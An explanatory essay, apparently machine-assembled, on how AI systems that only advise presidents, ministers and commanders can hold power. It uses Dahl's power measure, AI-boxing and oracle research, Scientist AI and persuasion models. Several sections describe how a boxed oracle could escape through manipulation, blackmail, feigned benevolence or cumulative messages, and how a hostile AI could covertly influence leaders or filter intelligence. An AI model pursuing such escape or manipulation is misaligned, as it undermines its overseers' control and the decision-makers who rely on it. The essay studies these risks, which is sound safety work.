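# The Power of AI Systems That Only Advise Heads of State, Ministers and Commanders

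## How an adviser with no means of acting can hold power

Advisory AI is artificial intelligence that only produces information, forecasts or recommendations for people to read before they decide something. Examples include a chatbot that answers a minister's questions about a treaty and a military program that ranks possible targets for an officer to choose from. These systems do not fire weapons or sign orders, but the people who read their output may control armies, budgets and police forces, so a purely advisory system may have great power over what states do.

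Suppose that satellite photographs show a neighbouring state's armoured brigades moving towards the border, and the president's generals disagree about why. The president asks a language model that her staff have connected to the intelligence files whether the neighbour is preparing to attack. Its two-paragraph answer gives an 80 per cent chance of an attack within the week. She orders a mobilisation that evening. By morning, reservists are reporting to barracks and trains are carrying tanks to the border.

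The simplest form of the argument is that the adviser changes a leader's decision and the army carries it out. Few people would dispute that the army carries out the decision, since that is what a chain of command is for. People disagree more about whether the adviser changed it. If the president had already made up her mind, or if her generals would have persuaded her to do the same thing an hour later, the model's answer made no difference. The argument also applies to human aides, who have influenced rulers for as long as there have been courts. Unlike those aides, an AI adviser may be a commercial product that thousands of other officials consult on the same day.

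### Terms

Advisory AI has no actuators, which are means of changing the world directly, such as a robot, a payment account or the controls of a weapon. AI safety writers use the word oracle for an AI system designed only to answer questions, and they have long argued about how dangerous one would be. Few commercial products are oracles in this strict sense. The model that answers a minister's question in one window may write and run software in another, so "advisory" often describes the job someone has given a system rather than everything it could do.

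Some advisory systems have a narrow task. *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to strengthen human judgement, includes programs that help doctors diagnose patients among existing "AI advisors", and observes that such tools tend to improve quite narrow abilities. A general chatbot is not limited to one task, so a head of government can ask it about a tax bill and a blockade in the same sitting.

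A decision-maker is a person with legal authority to commit a state or its armed forces: a president, a minister, a commander. The person with legal authority may not have real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome. Reliance is how often and how closely a person follows advice. Reliance can be reasonable. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how military cadets and the public respond to machine advice, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a targeting system with only twenty people and performed about as well as a cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. But a commander who relies on such a tool also has far fewer colleagues who might spot a mistake.

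Latent power is the capacity to change important decisions that comes with a position, whether or not anyone uses it. A night guard with the keys to a vault has latent power over its contents even if he never opens the door. A low-trust position is a role in which an unreliable or ill-intentioned holder can do only limited harm before others notice and step in. Whether advising a government is a low-trust position depends on how much latent power the adviser has.

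### Where the answer comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The company that develops it first adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of writing. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on grades for the model's own answers, so that it answers questions usefully and declines some of them. Someone has to decide what earns a good grade, including whether the model should state a probability or stay vague, how much weight it should give official sources, and when it should give a warning.

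Many developers write these choices down in a document that sets out how the model should behave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how societies might prepare for very fast AI progress, describes how one adviser might help a politician advance his narrow self-interest, while another might refuse and offer only advice that serves the public. The essay argues that early work on such documents could substantially affect the decisions leaders eventually make. A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour, so *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' specifications. Its examples include one answer that favours influencing people too subtly for them to notice, and another that favours giving them relevant information and letting them choose.

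The deployer, the organisation that configures the model and puts it to use, also influences the advice. It writes standing instructions, which the user may never see, and chooses which files the model can search. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) prints the full instructions from a military simulation. They tell each model that it is the decision authority of a nation, that it should treat its choices as having real consequences for human lives, and that it may take up to three actions a day, plus unlimited messages, for fourteen days. That experiment cast the models as rulers. A defence ministry would write something milder, perhaps "be brief, offer three options, assume our allies will honour the treaty", but each of those phrases would influence the answer before the president typed anything.

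The user's question comes last, and its wording matters too. "Is the rival preparing to attack?" directs the model towards evidence of an attack, while "What could explain these movements?" leaves room for an annual exercise, a bluff, or a neighbour who fears invasion himself. The president in the example sees her question and the reply, but probably not the training or the instructions.

### Dahl's measure of power

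In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in a way that suits this problem well. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. By this definition, a policeman who diverts traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would have kept right anyway.

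Dahl turned the idea into a subtraction. Let *w* be something A does and *x* a response from B. The amount of A's power, which he labelled *M* after the German *Macht*, is

*M* = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*).

Dahl's own example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading, *M*, is 0.98. For the president, let *x* be mobilisation and *w* the answer that an attack is likely. With invented figures, if she would mobilise with probability 0.7 after reading that answer and 0.2 without it, *M* is 0.5. If her generals would have brought her to 0.7 without the answer, *M* is zero.

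The measure depends on what the model's answer is compared with. A president who consults the model every morning always gets an answer, so the useful comparison is with a different answer rather than with silence. If the chance of mobilisation is 0.70 after an alarming answer and would have been 0.05 after a reassuring one, the difference is 0.65. That difference is a fair measure of the model's latent power over this decision, and the model has that power even when its answer is accurate.

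Dahl added two conditions that an investigator can check. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. He imagined a company whose president announces every new policy and gets instant obedience. Someone then discovers that the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first. Dahl thought that a record of who took which position, and when, would clear up much of the mystery around White House aides such as Harry Hopkins, who served Franklin Roosevelt, and Sherman Adams, who served Dwight Eisenhower.

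A recent episode meets both conditions, but *M* is still unknown. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes *Time* magazine's account of a December 2025 meeting at which President Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month. But Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked, and *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Nobody knows what Trump would have done without Grok's answer, so the second probability in Dahl's subtraction is missing.

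Dahl chose to confine power to relations among people, so applying his account to software goes further than he did. This calls for caution, because a high *M* doesn't always indicate power. A captain may stay in port because the barometer is falling, which gives the barometer a high *M*, but nobody thinks it has power over the captain. A barometer's reading depends almost entirely on air pressure, whereas a model's answer about the same satellite photographs can vary with its training, its instructions and the phrasing of the question. To the extent that the answer can vary while the facts stay the same, something other than the facts is helping to determine the decision. The power may then belong to the developer, the deployer or, if a model ever has aims of its own, the model.

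Dahl also warned that power can be hard to compare. He could get ten students to a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit, and he saw no valid way to say which of them had more power. The same problem arises in comparing a model that sways one president a great deal with a model that sways ten thousand officials slightly.

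### Four routes of influence

The subtraction shows how much A changes B's behaviour but not how A does it. Critics thought that Dahl and his followers focused too much on open disputes, in which one side visibly wins. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that a group also has power when it keeps a conflict from being aired, whether "consciously or unconsciously" (reproduced in *Lukes on power*, 2010). Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power may lie in shaping what people perceive and want, so that no conflict arises. Together, these ideas suggest four ways an adviser with no means of acting can affect what a state does.

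The simplest way for an adviser to hold power is to change what a leader believes. For example, an adviser might convince a president that an attack she thought unlikely is probable. This kind of influence is comparatively easy to examine afterwards, because the adviser's answer contains a claim that events may confirm or refute.

An adviser can also choose which options the decision-maker sees. Military decision-support systems routinely do this. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces them to the 1970s and describes how they generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander. Suppose the model offers the president full mobilisation, partial mobilisation or a pre-emptive strike. She chooses freely among the three but does not think to telephone the rival's leader, because that was not on the list. Her beliefs about the rival have not changed. This is the agenda power that Bachrach and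 Baratz described.

Filtering information influences a leader through what the adviser leaves out. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that "there are plenty of ways to be deceptive using only true facts". A summary of four hundred intelligence reports might be accurate in every sentence but omit the one report that mentions that the rival holds the same exercise every autumn. Filtering also changes beliefs, but it deserves separate treatment because checking the adviser's statements will not expose it. No one can eliminate filtering, because every summary leaves something out.

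The remaining route is lending authority to a choice already made. In October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was criticized for publishing an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a political dispute. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, reports the explanation from Lee's office that he had used Gemini to verify legal facts and not to make government decisions. Even on that account, *M* would be zero for Lee, who held his position anyway, but the answer could still have influenced legislators and voters who might have objected more loudly without it. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, wants leaders always to disclose where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She adds that a chatbot's list of sources is weak evidence of what produced the answer, so somebody has to spend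 time checking whether the sources support it.

Borrowed authority can also influence the leader. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A president who was 60 per cent sure of an attack may then act as though she were certain.

### Manipulation, error and bias

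All four routes can operate whether or not anyone intends them to. In deliberate manipulation, someone shapes the answer to influence the decision. An honest error is a false answer that nobody wanted. Unintended bias is a consistent lean in one direction that nobody chose, and it can arise in training. Stray expects that, at best, AI systems will change people's beliefs as a side effect of optimising some measure such as engagement. A model that learns to please its users could produce the effect Yarhi-Milo describes even if nobody at the company wanted to influence a president.

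Dahl's measure of power does not depend on these distinctions. He remarks that if his son went swimming every time he was asked to mow the lawn, Dahl would have a kind of negative power over the boy, whatever Dahl had intended. By the same reasoning, a chatbot whose warnings drove a suspicious general to do the opposite of what it advised would have power over that general.

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that a report had circulated through the military which placed components of a nuclear weapons program aboard the ship, then in the Middle East. One of their sources said the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese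 Ship* describes how it happened. An intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot drew a false conclusion from classified and public material. The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the text as a standard report, and sent it up the chain of command. Commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst at a special operations command found that the report was AI-generated. The military called off the boarding.

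The account rests on four unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was. The story may also be read as a success for human checking, since a person caught the error in time. Still, it is stronger evidence than the Grok episode that an adviser can influence a decision, because the false report was the stated ground for the operation, which stopped once the report was discredited. The commanders had never consulted a chatbot. They read what looked like an ordinary intelligence report, so a leader who refuses to use AI may still be acting on its output.

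The remedy depends a good deal on intention. A second, independent source will often expose an honest error, as a closer look at the cargo report did. A second source does less against bias if it is another official using the same model, because both officials will get answers that lean the same way. Manipulation is even harder to detect from past performance, because someone who controls the model's answers can leave them accurate for years and alter only the one about the brigades at the border.

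## The debate over AI systems that only answer questions

Long before any official had a chatbot, people who worried about very capable AI proposed keeping it in a "box", a sealed computer with no network connection and no machinery to control. Users would type in questions and read the replies, and nothing else would pass in or out. A program kept this way is an oracle in the strict sense. Its appeal is that it cannot send a payment or start a motor, and a person has to agree to whatever it proposes before anything happens.

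The usual reply is that giving an answer is itself a way of acting. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume for the sake of argument that the box around the system is perfect, and note that the system can still affect the world, though only through its answers. They count programs that feed readers news stories confirming their existing views as very weak examples of this that are already in use.

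*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea at length. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would have great power to direct the future, possibly towards flawed goals. Preventing this in general had proved considerably harder than researchers expected. An oracle, which only answers questions, seemed a smaller problem because its designers could concentrate on a single channel, and it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers.

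The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, and much of the remaining danger lay with the person reading its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke draw on that paper for a list of ways an oracle might get out: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly affect the world until someone releases it. In the last case, the reader may never consider releasing the oracle and may think he is taking good advice about something else. Tighter physical or technical isolation does not prevent any of these, because they all use the channel that the designers deliberately left open. In informal role-plays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began in 2002, the person playing the AI sometimes talked a human keeper into releasing it, but a handful of private games is weak evidence.

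### From the gatekeeper to the head of government

Most of this early work treated the oracle's escape as the disaster to avoid, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's model is built around that one event. In the model, someone asks a question and the oracle chooses one output from a long list. Most outputs end the exchange, but at least one, which they call *e*, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which earns the greatest possible reward. A sufficiently intelligent program built to maximise reward will therefore choose *e*. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, reasoning that a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle will also be safe against a weaker one.

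Escape matters so much in this model because the operator can give the system little else. A laboratory technician can connect it to the internet, where it might earn money, copy itself or hire people, but he cannot give it an army. A head of government already commands one, so a system whose advice she follows can get troops moved without leaving its box. It does not need an output like *e* to do this, since a statement such as "An attack is likely" is enough.

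In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that confining an AI to the internet restricts it less than people suppose, since the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. They also consider a hostile AI that still depends on human labour because robots are not yet good enough. They expect that it could increase its power by covertly influencing global leaders, among other ways.

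Some of the older worry also applies to the president in the earlier example. She too has one channel and reads the answers herself, and she often knows less about the question than the system appears to. But a gatekeeper is told to refuse one particular request, which he can usually recognise, and he risks almost nothing by refusing because the machine stays where it was. The president has no such safe reply. She opened the conversation because she has to decide something, and even leaving the army in barracks could lose her a province. She also reads the answers hoping for help, rather than checking each one for a trick as a gatekeeper does.

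That makes the leader easier to influence, but other differences limit the danger. A keeper's single lapse could be irreversible, whereas a president who gets bad advice about grain prices can stop listening. She also has ministers, generals and perhaps a parliament who may object, while the keeper may be alone on a night shift. And an adviser can only get done what the ruler is willing to order. An AI that advises a ruler would therefore have less power than an escaped superintelligence, but it would need far less skill to gain that power, and it would not need hostile aims. The chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship was not trying to escape, but the report still put boarding teams on alert.

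### Tools and agents

A famous exchange in 2012 was about whether people could have the benefits of very capable AI without letting it act. That May, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

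Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which searches through possible routes, finds a good one and displays it. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or ask for another, and the software does nothing to make her take it. In his more abstract version, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action *A* would most increase some quantity *P*, given data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*. A tool instead summarises the calculation in a user-friendly way, explaining what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions would also score well. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could work like this.

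Yudkowsky replied the following month, and much of his argument was that this summary would be hard to write. A route is easy to judge because drivers understand roads and agree that a quicker journey is better. A plan to cure a disease has far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the program must pick out the ones worth mentioning. To do that well, it needs some model of what its readers care about. Much of the problem of giving an agent the right goals therefore returns in the tool's second step. Yudkowsky did not rule the approach out, but he argued that its safety was not obvious and that some people needed to specialise in studying it.

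For a tool that advises a president, *D* would be the intelligence files, *P* something like national security, and *A* perhaps mobilisation. The tool's user-friendly summary would have to leave out most of the calculation. It could omit how the neighbour would react to the mobilisation and still be accurate in every line. This is the filtering described earlier, and it happens even in a tool that works exactly as Karnofsky intended.

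Each man was right about something. The pause between advice and action does give people a chance to say no, and the US military used such a pause when it called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. But a veto is only useful to people who have grounds for using it, which depends on whether they can check the answer from other sources with reasonable effort and expense in the time available. A driver can check by looking out of the window, but a president who is told at midnight that brigades are moving may have to choose before anyone can send another satellite over the border.

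The distinction between tools and agents has also become harder to apply to products. By early 2025, the leading AI companies were focusing on general-purpose agents. A deployer can now turn a tool into an agent in an afternoon by connecting the model to other software.

### Answers from a short list

If free text gives an oracle too much room to manipulate its reader, designers can restrict it to a list *L* of permitted answers and make sure that none of them could lead to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a low-bandwidth oracle. In their model, *e* is no longer available. To allow more varied answers, designers can estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages.

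The oracle still needs a reason to answer well. Suppose *L* contains the names of companies, and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. When the week is over, the designers rank the companies by performance and give the oracle the reward

*R* = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one the oracle named. With eight companies, naming the best earns 1, naming the second best earns 6/7, and naming the worst earns nothing. It is essential that the oracle's reward depends on this one answer alone. If the reward depended on events many questions later, the oracle could do better by giving a series of answers that were each harmless but dangerous in combination.

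Bandwidth is the amount of information an answer can carry, measured in bits. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. For eight options that is 3, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, are enough to find the chosen one. A yes or no carries at most 1 bit. The two-paragraph reply the president received might run to 900 characters. At 5 bits per character, which is enough for 32 different symbols, it could carry up to 4,500 bits.

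Cutting an oracle's answer from 4,500 bits to 1 may reduce its power very little. Suppose the president's oracle can answer only "attack" or "no attack". If she would mobilise with probability 0.70 after the first answer and 0.05 after the second, Dahl's *M* is 0.65, the same as it was with two paragraphs of prose. The number of bits limits how many different messages the oracle can send, but not how much a message changes what she does.

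A one-word answer might persuade the president less. If the chance of mobilisation after "attack" fell to 0.40, *M* would fall to 0.35, and the restriction would have done some good by leaving no room for flattery or selective evidence. But it also leaves no room for reasons, so a president who might have noticed that the argument depends on one blurred photograph can only accept the answer or ignore it.

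A larger difficulty is deciding which answers are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke count an answer as safe if it will not lead to the oracle's release, which designers can judge fairly well beforehand. The word "yes", for example, is very unlikely to persuade a technician to open the box. For a ruler, the safety of "attack" depends on whether the neighbour is preparing to attack, which is what she is trying to find out. Nobody can know that when drawing up the list, *L*. Whoever draws it up also decides which options she sees, and so gains the agenda power that Bachrach and Baratz described.

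Low bandwidth also gives less protection when answers accumulate. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. The designers might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Unless they can verify the first half before they request the second, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message. A president who received thirty 3-bit briefings in a month would have received 90 bits, enough for eighteen characters. In a presidential office, a series of defensible steps seems a more likely danger than a hidden message. Reinforcing the border, cancelling talks and recalling the ambassador might each look prudent at the time but together lead to war.

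The remedy is to check each answer before asking the next question, and governments can seldom do that. Where success is hard to judge, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a comparison. A funder could support the research project that the oracle recommends along with one picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. A science ministry could do this with grants. A defence ministry has only one border crisis at a time and cannot mobilise in a randomly chosen half of it. (Their paper's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is also meant to stop an oracle from manipulating its way to release, and does so by rewarding only predictions that nobody reads.)

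### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Low bandwidth limits what a system can say but does not change its aims. Bengio and his co-authors propose a system with no aims, called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the range of actions open to a system), and argue that an AI poses the dangers of loss of control only if it has all three. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would have almost no affordances because its only output would be a probability.

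The claim that a question-answering system has few affordances, or ways to act on the world, is weakest when its reader is a ruler. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with locked-in syndrome, a condition that leaves people awake but almost completely paralysed, and say that such a person has no affordances. But many people with the condition communicate by moving their eyes, and the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking. A trusted adviser who could only blink would have considerable influence over a king who asked him questions, so what an adviser can do depends a great deal on who is listening.

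Nearly everything therefore depends on the system having no goals. The system has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain the available data and weights each one. An inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and estimates the probability of *Y* given *X* by averaging over the theories. If one theory of the troop movements implies a 90 per cent chance of attack, another implies 10 per cent, and the evidence supports them equally, the system should report 50 per cent. A conventionally trained model might settle on one theory arbitrarily and confidently report its figure.

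The weights follow Bayes' rule. A theory gets more weight if it makes the observed data likely, and its starting weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. A theory with 10 extra bits of instructions for pursuing a hidden purpose therefore starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without them. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work against hidden agendas, though they say the threat needs more research.

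The design also separates whether someone wrote a sentence from whether the sentence is true. Language models learn from human text, which includes things people wrote because they were mistaken, frightened or trying to win an argument. Given a general's memo predicting war, Scientist AI would accept that the general wrote it and separately estimate how likely war is. An approaching war could explain the memo, but so could the general's hopes for a larger budget.

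Training would give a system a stake in the outcome if it rewarded the system for the effects of its answers. A chatbot graded by its developer on users' approval has something like a stake in winning that approval. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires training to be "consequence-invariant". The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and nobody adjusts it or chooses between versions of it because of what happened after people read its forecasts. It may predict that a warning would lead to mobilisation, but its training neither rewards nor penalises it for causing mobilisation. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has no obvious way to pursue a plan across a month of briefings.

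A small technical choice can introduce an ordinary preference. The 2025 paper gives the example of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. A classifier trained only to fit the data has no preference among categories, but making one category count double gives it one. A defence ministry might well want a warning system that treats a missed attack as worse than a false alarm. A disinterested predictor would have to leave that judgement out of the probability, and the president would make it openly when deciding how much risk to accept.

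The 2026 paper adds a mathematical bound. Suppose that among all the predictors that do equally well on the training objective, the dangerous ones never make up more than a fraction *R*, and that training can multiply that fraction by at most *C*. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

For illustration, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The multiplication is simple, but it is hard to show that both numbers are small for a real system, and the paper relies on arguments and assumptions to do so. Its main argument is that a disaster would take many mutually consistent wrong answers, and that training which never rewards consequences would not favor such a pattern.

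That argument applies much better to a machine plotting to take over than to a president handling a border crisis, where one wrong answer can start a war. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, or people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. They measure safety against the best estimate the data allow, which may be wrong. They also set aside the possibility that someone rigs the data or the starting assumptions so that an honest calculation leads to harm, although a developer or an intelligence service that wanted to influence a leader might try this.

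The 2025 paper also accepts that an oracle's answers affect the world because they inform users who act, and that "even a question-answering oracle may be viewed as an agent" for that reason. It gives the example of a system that aims at long-term accuracy, which could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. The admission matters because it comes from researchers who think a non-agentic AI can be built. Removing a system's goals removes one reason for it to manipulate a president, but it does not lower *M* and might even raise it, since a leader has good grounds to rely more on an adviser with no agenda.

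Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. They have in mind software that runs this loop, but a government could run it with people. For example, a president could ask each morning how best to weaken her rival, give the orders, and add the day's reports to the next morning's question. She would be supplying both the goal and the means of acting.

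As a safeguard, the designers would have a second copy of the system estimate the risk that releasing an answer would cause harm, and withhold the answer if that risk was above a set limit. They give the example of a forecast that would sway an election. This safeguard is awkward in statecraft because someone must decide what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. A refusal can also reveal information: if the system regularly answers questions about the neighbour's army and then declines one, the president may infer something about the answer it withheld.

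The project advanced in 2026, mainly in theory and funding. Bengio had founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero says its guiding idea is that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world unfolds. The paper with the safety bound, dated July 2026, sets out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but does not give a finished algorithm. In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on making AI systems safe as a whole, treats the predictor as one component that would still need independent verification and operational controls.

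LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine article from November. Their first job will be to monitor other AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm. Such a guardrail could not stop a president from ordering a mobilisation after reading an honest forecast.

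## What models of advice show about an adviser's power over a decision

Even an honest forecast can determine whether a president mobilises troops, and how often it does depends on what she could have found out without it. Economists have studied such advice for more than forty years, mostly with human advisers in mind. Their models are simple games in which one person knows something, another has the right to act, and each does as well as possible given what the other is doing. The adviser's power differs considerably between these games because of a few assumptions that may or may not fit a language model.

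### Decisions that the leader only signs

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. They say that even a country's president has real control over only a few of her government's choices.

Suppose an environment minister is choosing among thirty proposed flood defences. They look alike on paper, but a few would send the water into a town downstream, so she would rather build nothing than pick one at random. She studies the proposals and has probability *E* of learning what each would do. Her AI adviser has probability *e* of learning the same facts. If she knows the facts, she picks the scheme she likes best, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows them, she approves its recommendation, because an informed recommendation is better than building nothing. The adviser therefore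 in effect makes the decision in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

With a busy minister and a capable adviser, *E* might be 0.1 and *e* 0.9. The adviser then decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, the minister decides 10 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 9 per cent nobody knows enough to build anything. If *E* and *e* are both 0.6, the adviser's share falls to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent. In both cases the minister has the same legal powers and signs every approval herself.

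A high share does little harm if the minister and the adviser want the same things. Let *B* be the value to her of the best scheme, and let α be the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the adviser's favourite. Leaving aside the effort she spends on studying, her average benefit is

[*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α] × *B*.

If their goals match perfectly (α = 1), the busy minister gets 0.91*B*, while the minister who knows the facts 60 per cent of the time gets 0.84*B* because her adviser is less well informed. In that case, leaving most decisions to a good adviser works better. If α is 0.5, the figures fall to about 0.51*B* and 0.72*B*, and the minister's own knowledge is worth much more. Even then, the busy minister does five times as well as she would alone, so it can be sensible for a leader to approve advice she cannot check.

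Aghion and Tirole also explain why leaders approve advice without checking it. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each of them, and a short deadline leaves time for only a cursory check. Trust also makes leaders check less. When the adviser is informed with probability *e*, the minister's expected gain from learning the facts herself is (1 − α*e*)*B*. If *e* is 0.9 and they share goals perfectly (α = 1), that gain is only a tenth of *B*, so a good adviser gives her little reason to study, and *E* may fall further over the years.

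An adviser with different goals may prefer to keep the decision-maker ignorant. Let β be the fraction of its best outcome that the adviser can expect when she chooses for herself, and let *e* be the probability that the adviser knows the facts. In this model, the adviser gains from making her investigation easier only if β is greater than *e*. An adviser that knows the facts 90 per cent of the time would therefore withhold helpful background even if β were 0.8. It is an open question whether a language model has anything like a private benefit, but its developer or deployer may well have one.

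The result is least reassuring for decisions that can end in disaster. Approving a recommendation unchecked makes sense only if the adviser's choice is, on average, better than doing nothing. That is a fair assumption for most flood defences, but an ill-chosen war could be far worse than inaction. If α might be negative, the minister should sometimes ignore an adviser who knows much more than she does. She cannot observe α, so she has to judge when to do this without knowing its value.

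### Vague answers from a biased adviser

A leader who knows that her adviser wants something different can discount what it tells her. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information the adviser can still convey. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener cannot verify it directly.

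In a simple example, a finance minister must decide how much to add to the army's budget, from nothing up to $15 billion. Before she hears any advice, every amount in that range is equally likely to be right. The adviser knows the right amount but wants her to spend $0.75 billion more, and she knows about this bias. For each of them, the loss from a decision grows with the square of its distance from their own ideal amount. If the $15 billion range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adviser's bias *b* is 0.05.

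The minister cannot take a precise figure at face value, because the adviser would then add $0.75 billion to it. If she always subtracted $0.75 billion, the adviser would add $1.5 billion, and so on without end. Vague statements are more stable. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in, and the minister then spends the amount in the middle of that interval. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

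Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, derives the intervals for this case. An adviser whose information falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would shade its report. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, and that *N* intervals fit only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

When *b* is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can choose among at most three messages with different meanings.

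| Message | Right increase ($ billion) | Minister spends ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 to 7 | 4.5 |
| Large | 7 to 15 | 11 |

If the right increase is exactly $2 billion, the adviser would prefer $2.75 billion, which is $1.75 billion away from both $1 billion and $4.5 billion. It gains nothing by exaggerating, because the next message up would lead the minister to choose an increase too large even for the adviser.

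Two messages are possible only if *b* is below 0.25, which is $3.75 billion here. At or above that level, only one message is left, and the minister spends $7.5 billion whatever the adviser tells her.

An adviser with a known bias therefore loses much of its influence. Over all the possible needs, the minister still spends $7.5 billion on average, the same as if she always spent the right amount. But she learns the need only roughly, so her typical error is about $1.9 billion with three messages, compared with $4.3 billion when the advice is worthless. The vagueness hurts the adviser too, and both would be better off if the adviser could credibly say more.

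By Dahl's measure, this adviser still has a good deal of power, since its message can raise spending from $1 billion to $11 billion. But the message depends on the facts, as the barometer's reading did, and if the adviser slanted it to serve its own purposes, the minister would stop listening.

### Warnings that the leader has reason to believe

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, reached a less comforting result by having the adviser commit in advance to a rule for what to report in each situation. The leader knows the rule. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict, but the same numbers apply to the president and the troops on her border.

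She thinks the chance of an attack is 0.3, and she will mobilise if it reaches 0.5. This threshold implies that she considers a needless mobilisation and a missed attack equally bad. The adviser wants her to mobilise whether or not an attack is coming. If it simply told her the truth, she would mobilise 30 per cent of the time.

The adviser does better with a rule that mixes true and false warnings. It always warns of a real attack, and it also warns in 3/7 of the cases in which no attack is coming. In a hundred such crises, the thirty real attacks produce thirty warnings, and the seventy crises without an attack produce another thirty. Half of all warnings are true, so each one raises the president's estimate to exactly 0.5, the threshold at which the calculation assumes she mobilises. She therefore mobilises 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as under full disclosure.

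The president knows that the adviser sometimes gives false warnings, and she accounts for this correctly. Correct updating requires only that her beliefs average out to the original 0.3, and they do: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The adviser can choose any distribution of beliefs with that average, and it chooses the one that brings her belief to the threshold as often as possible.

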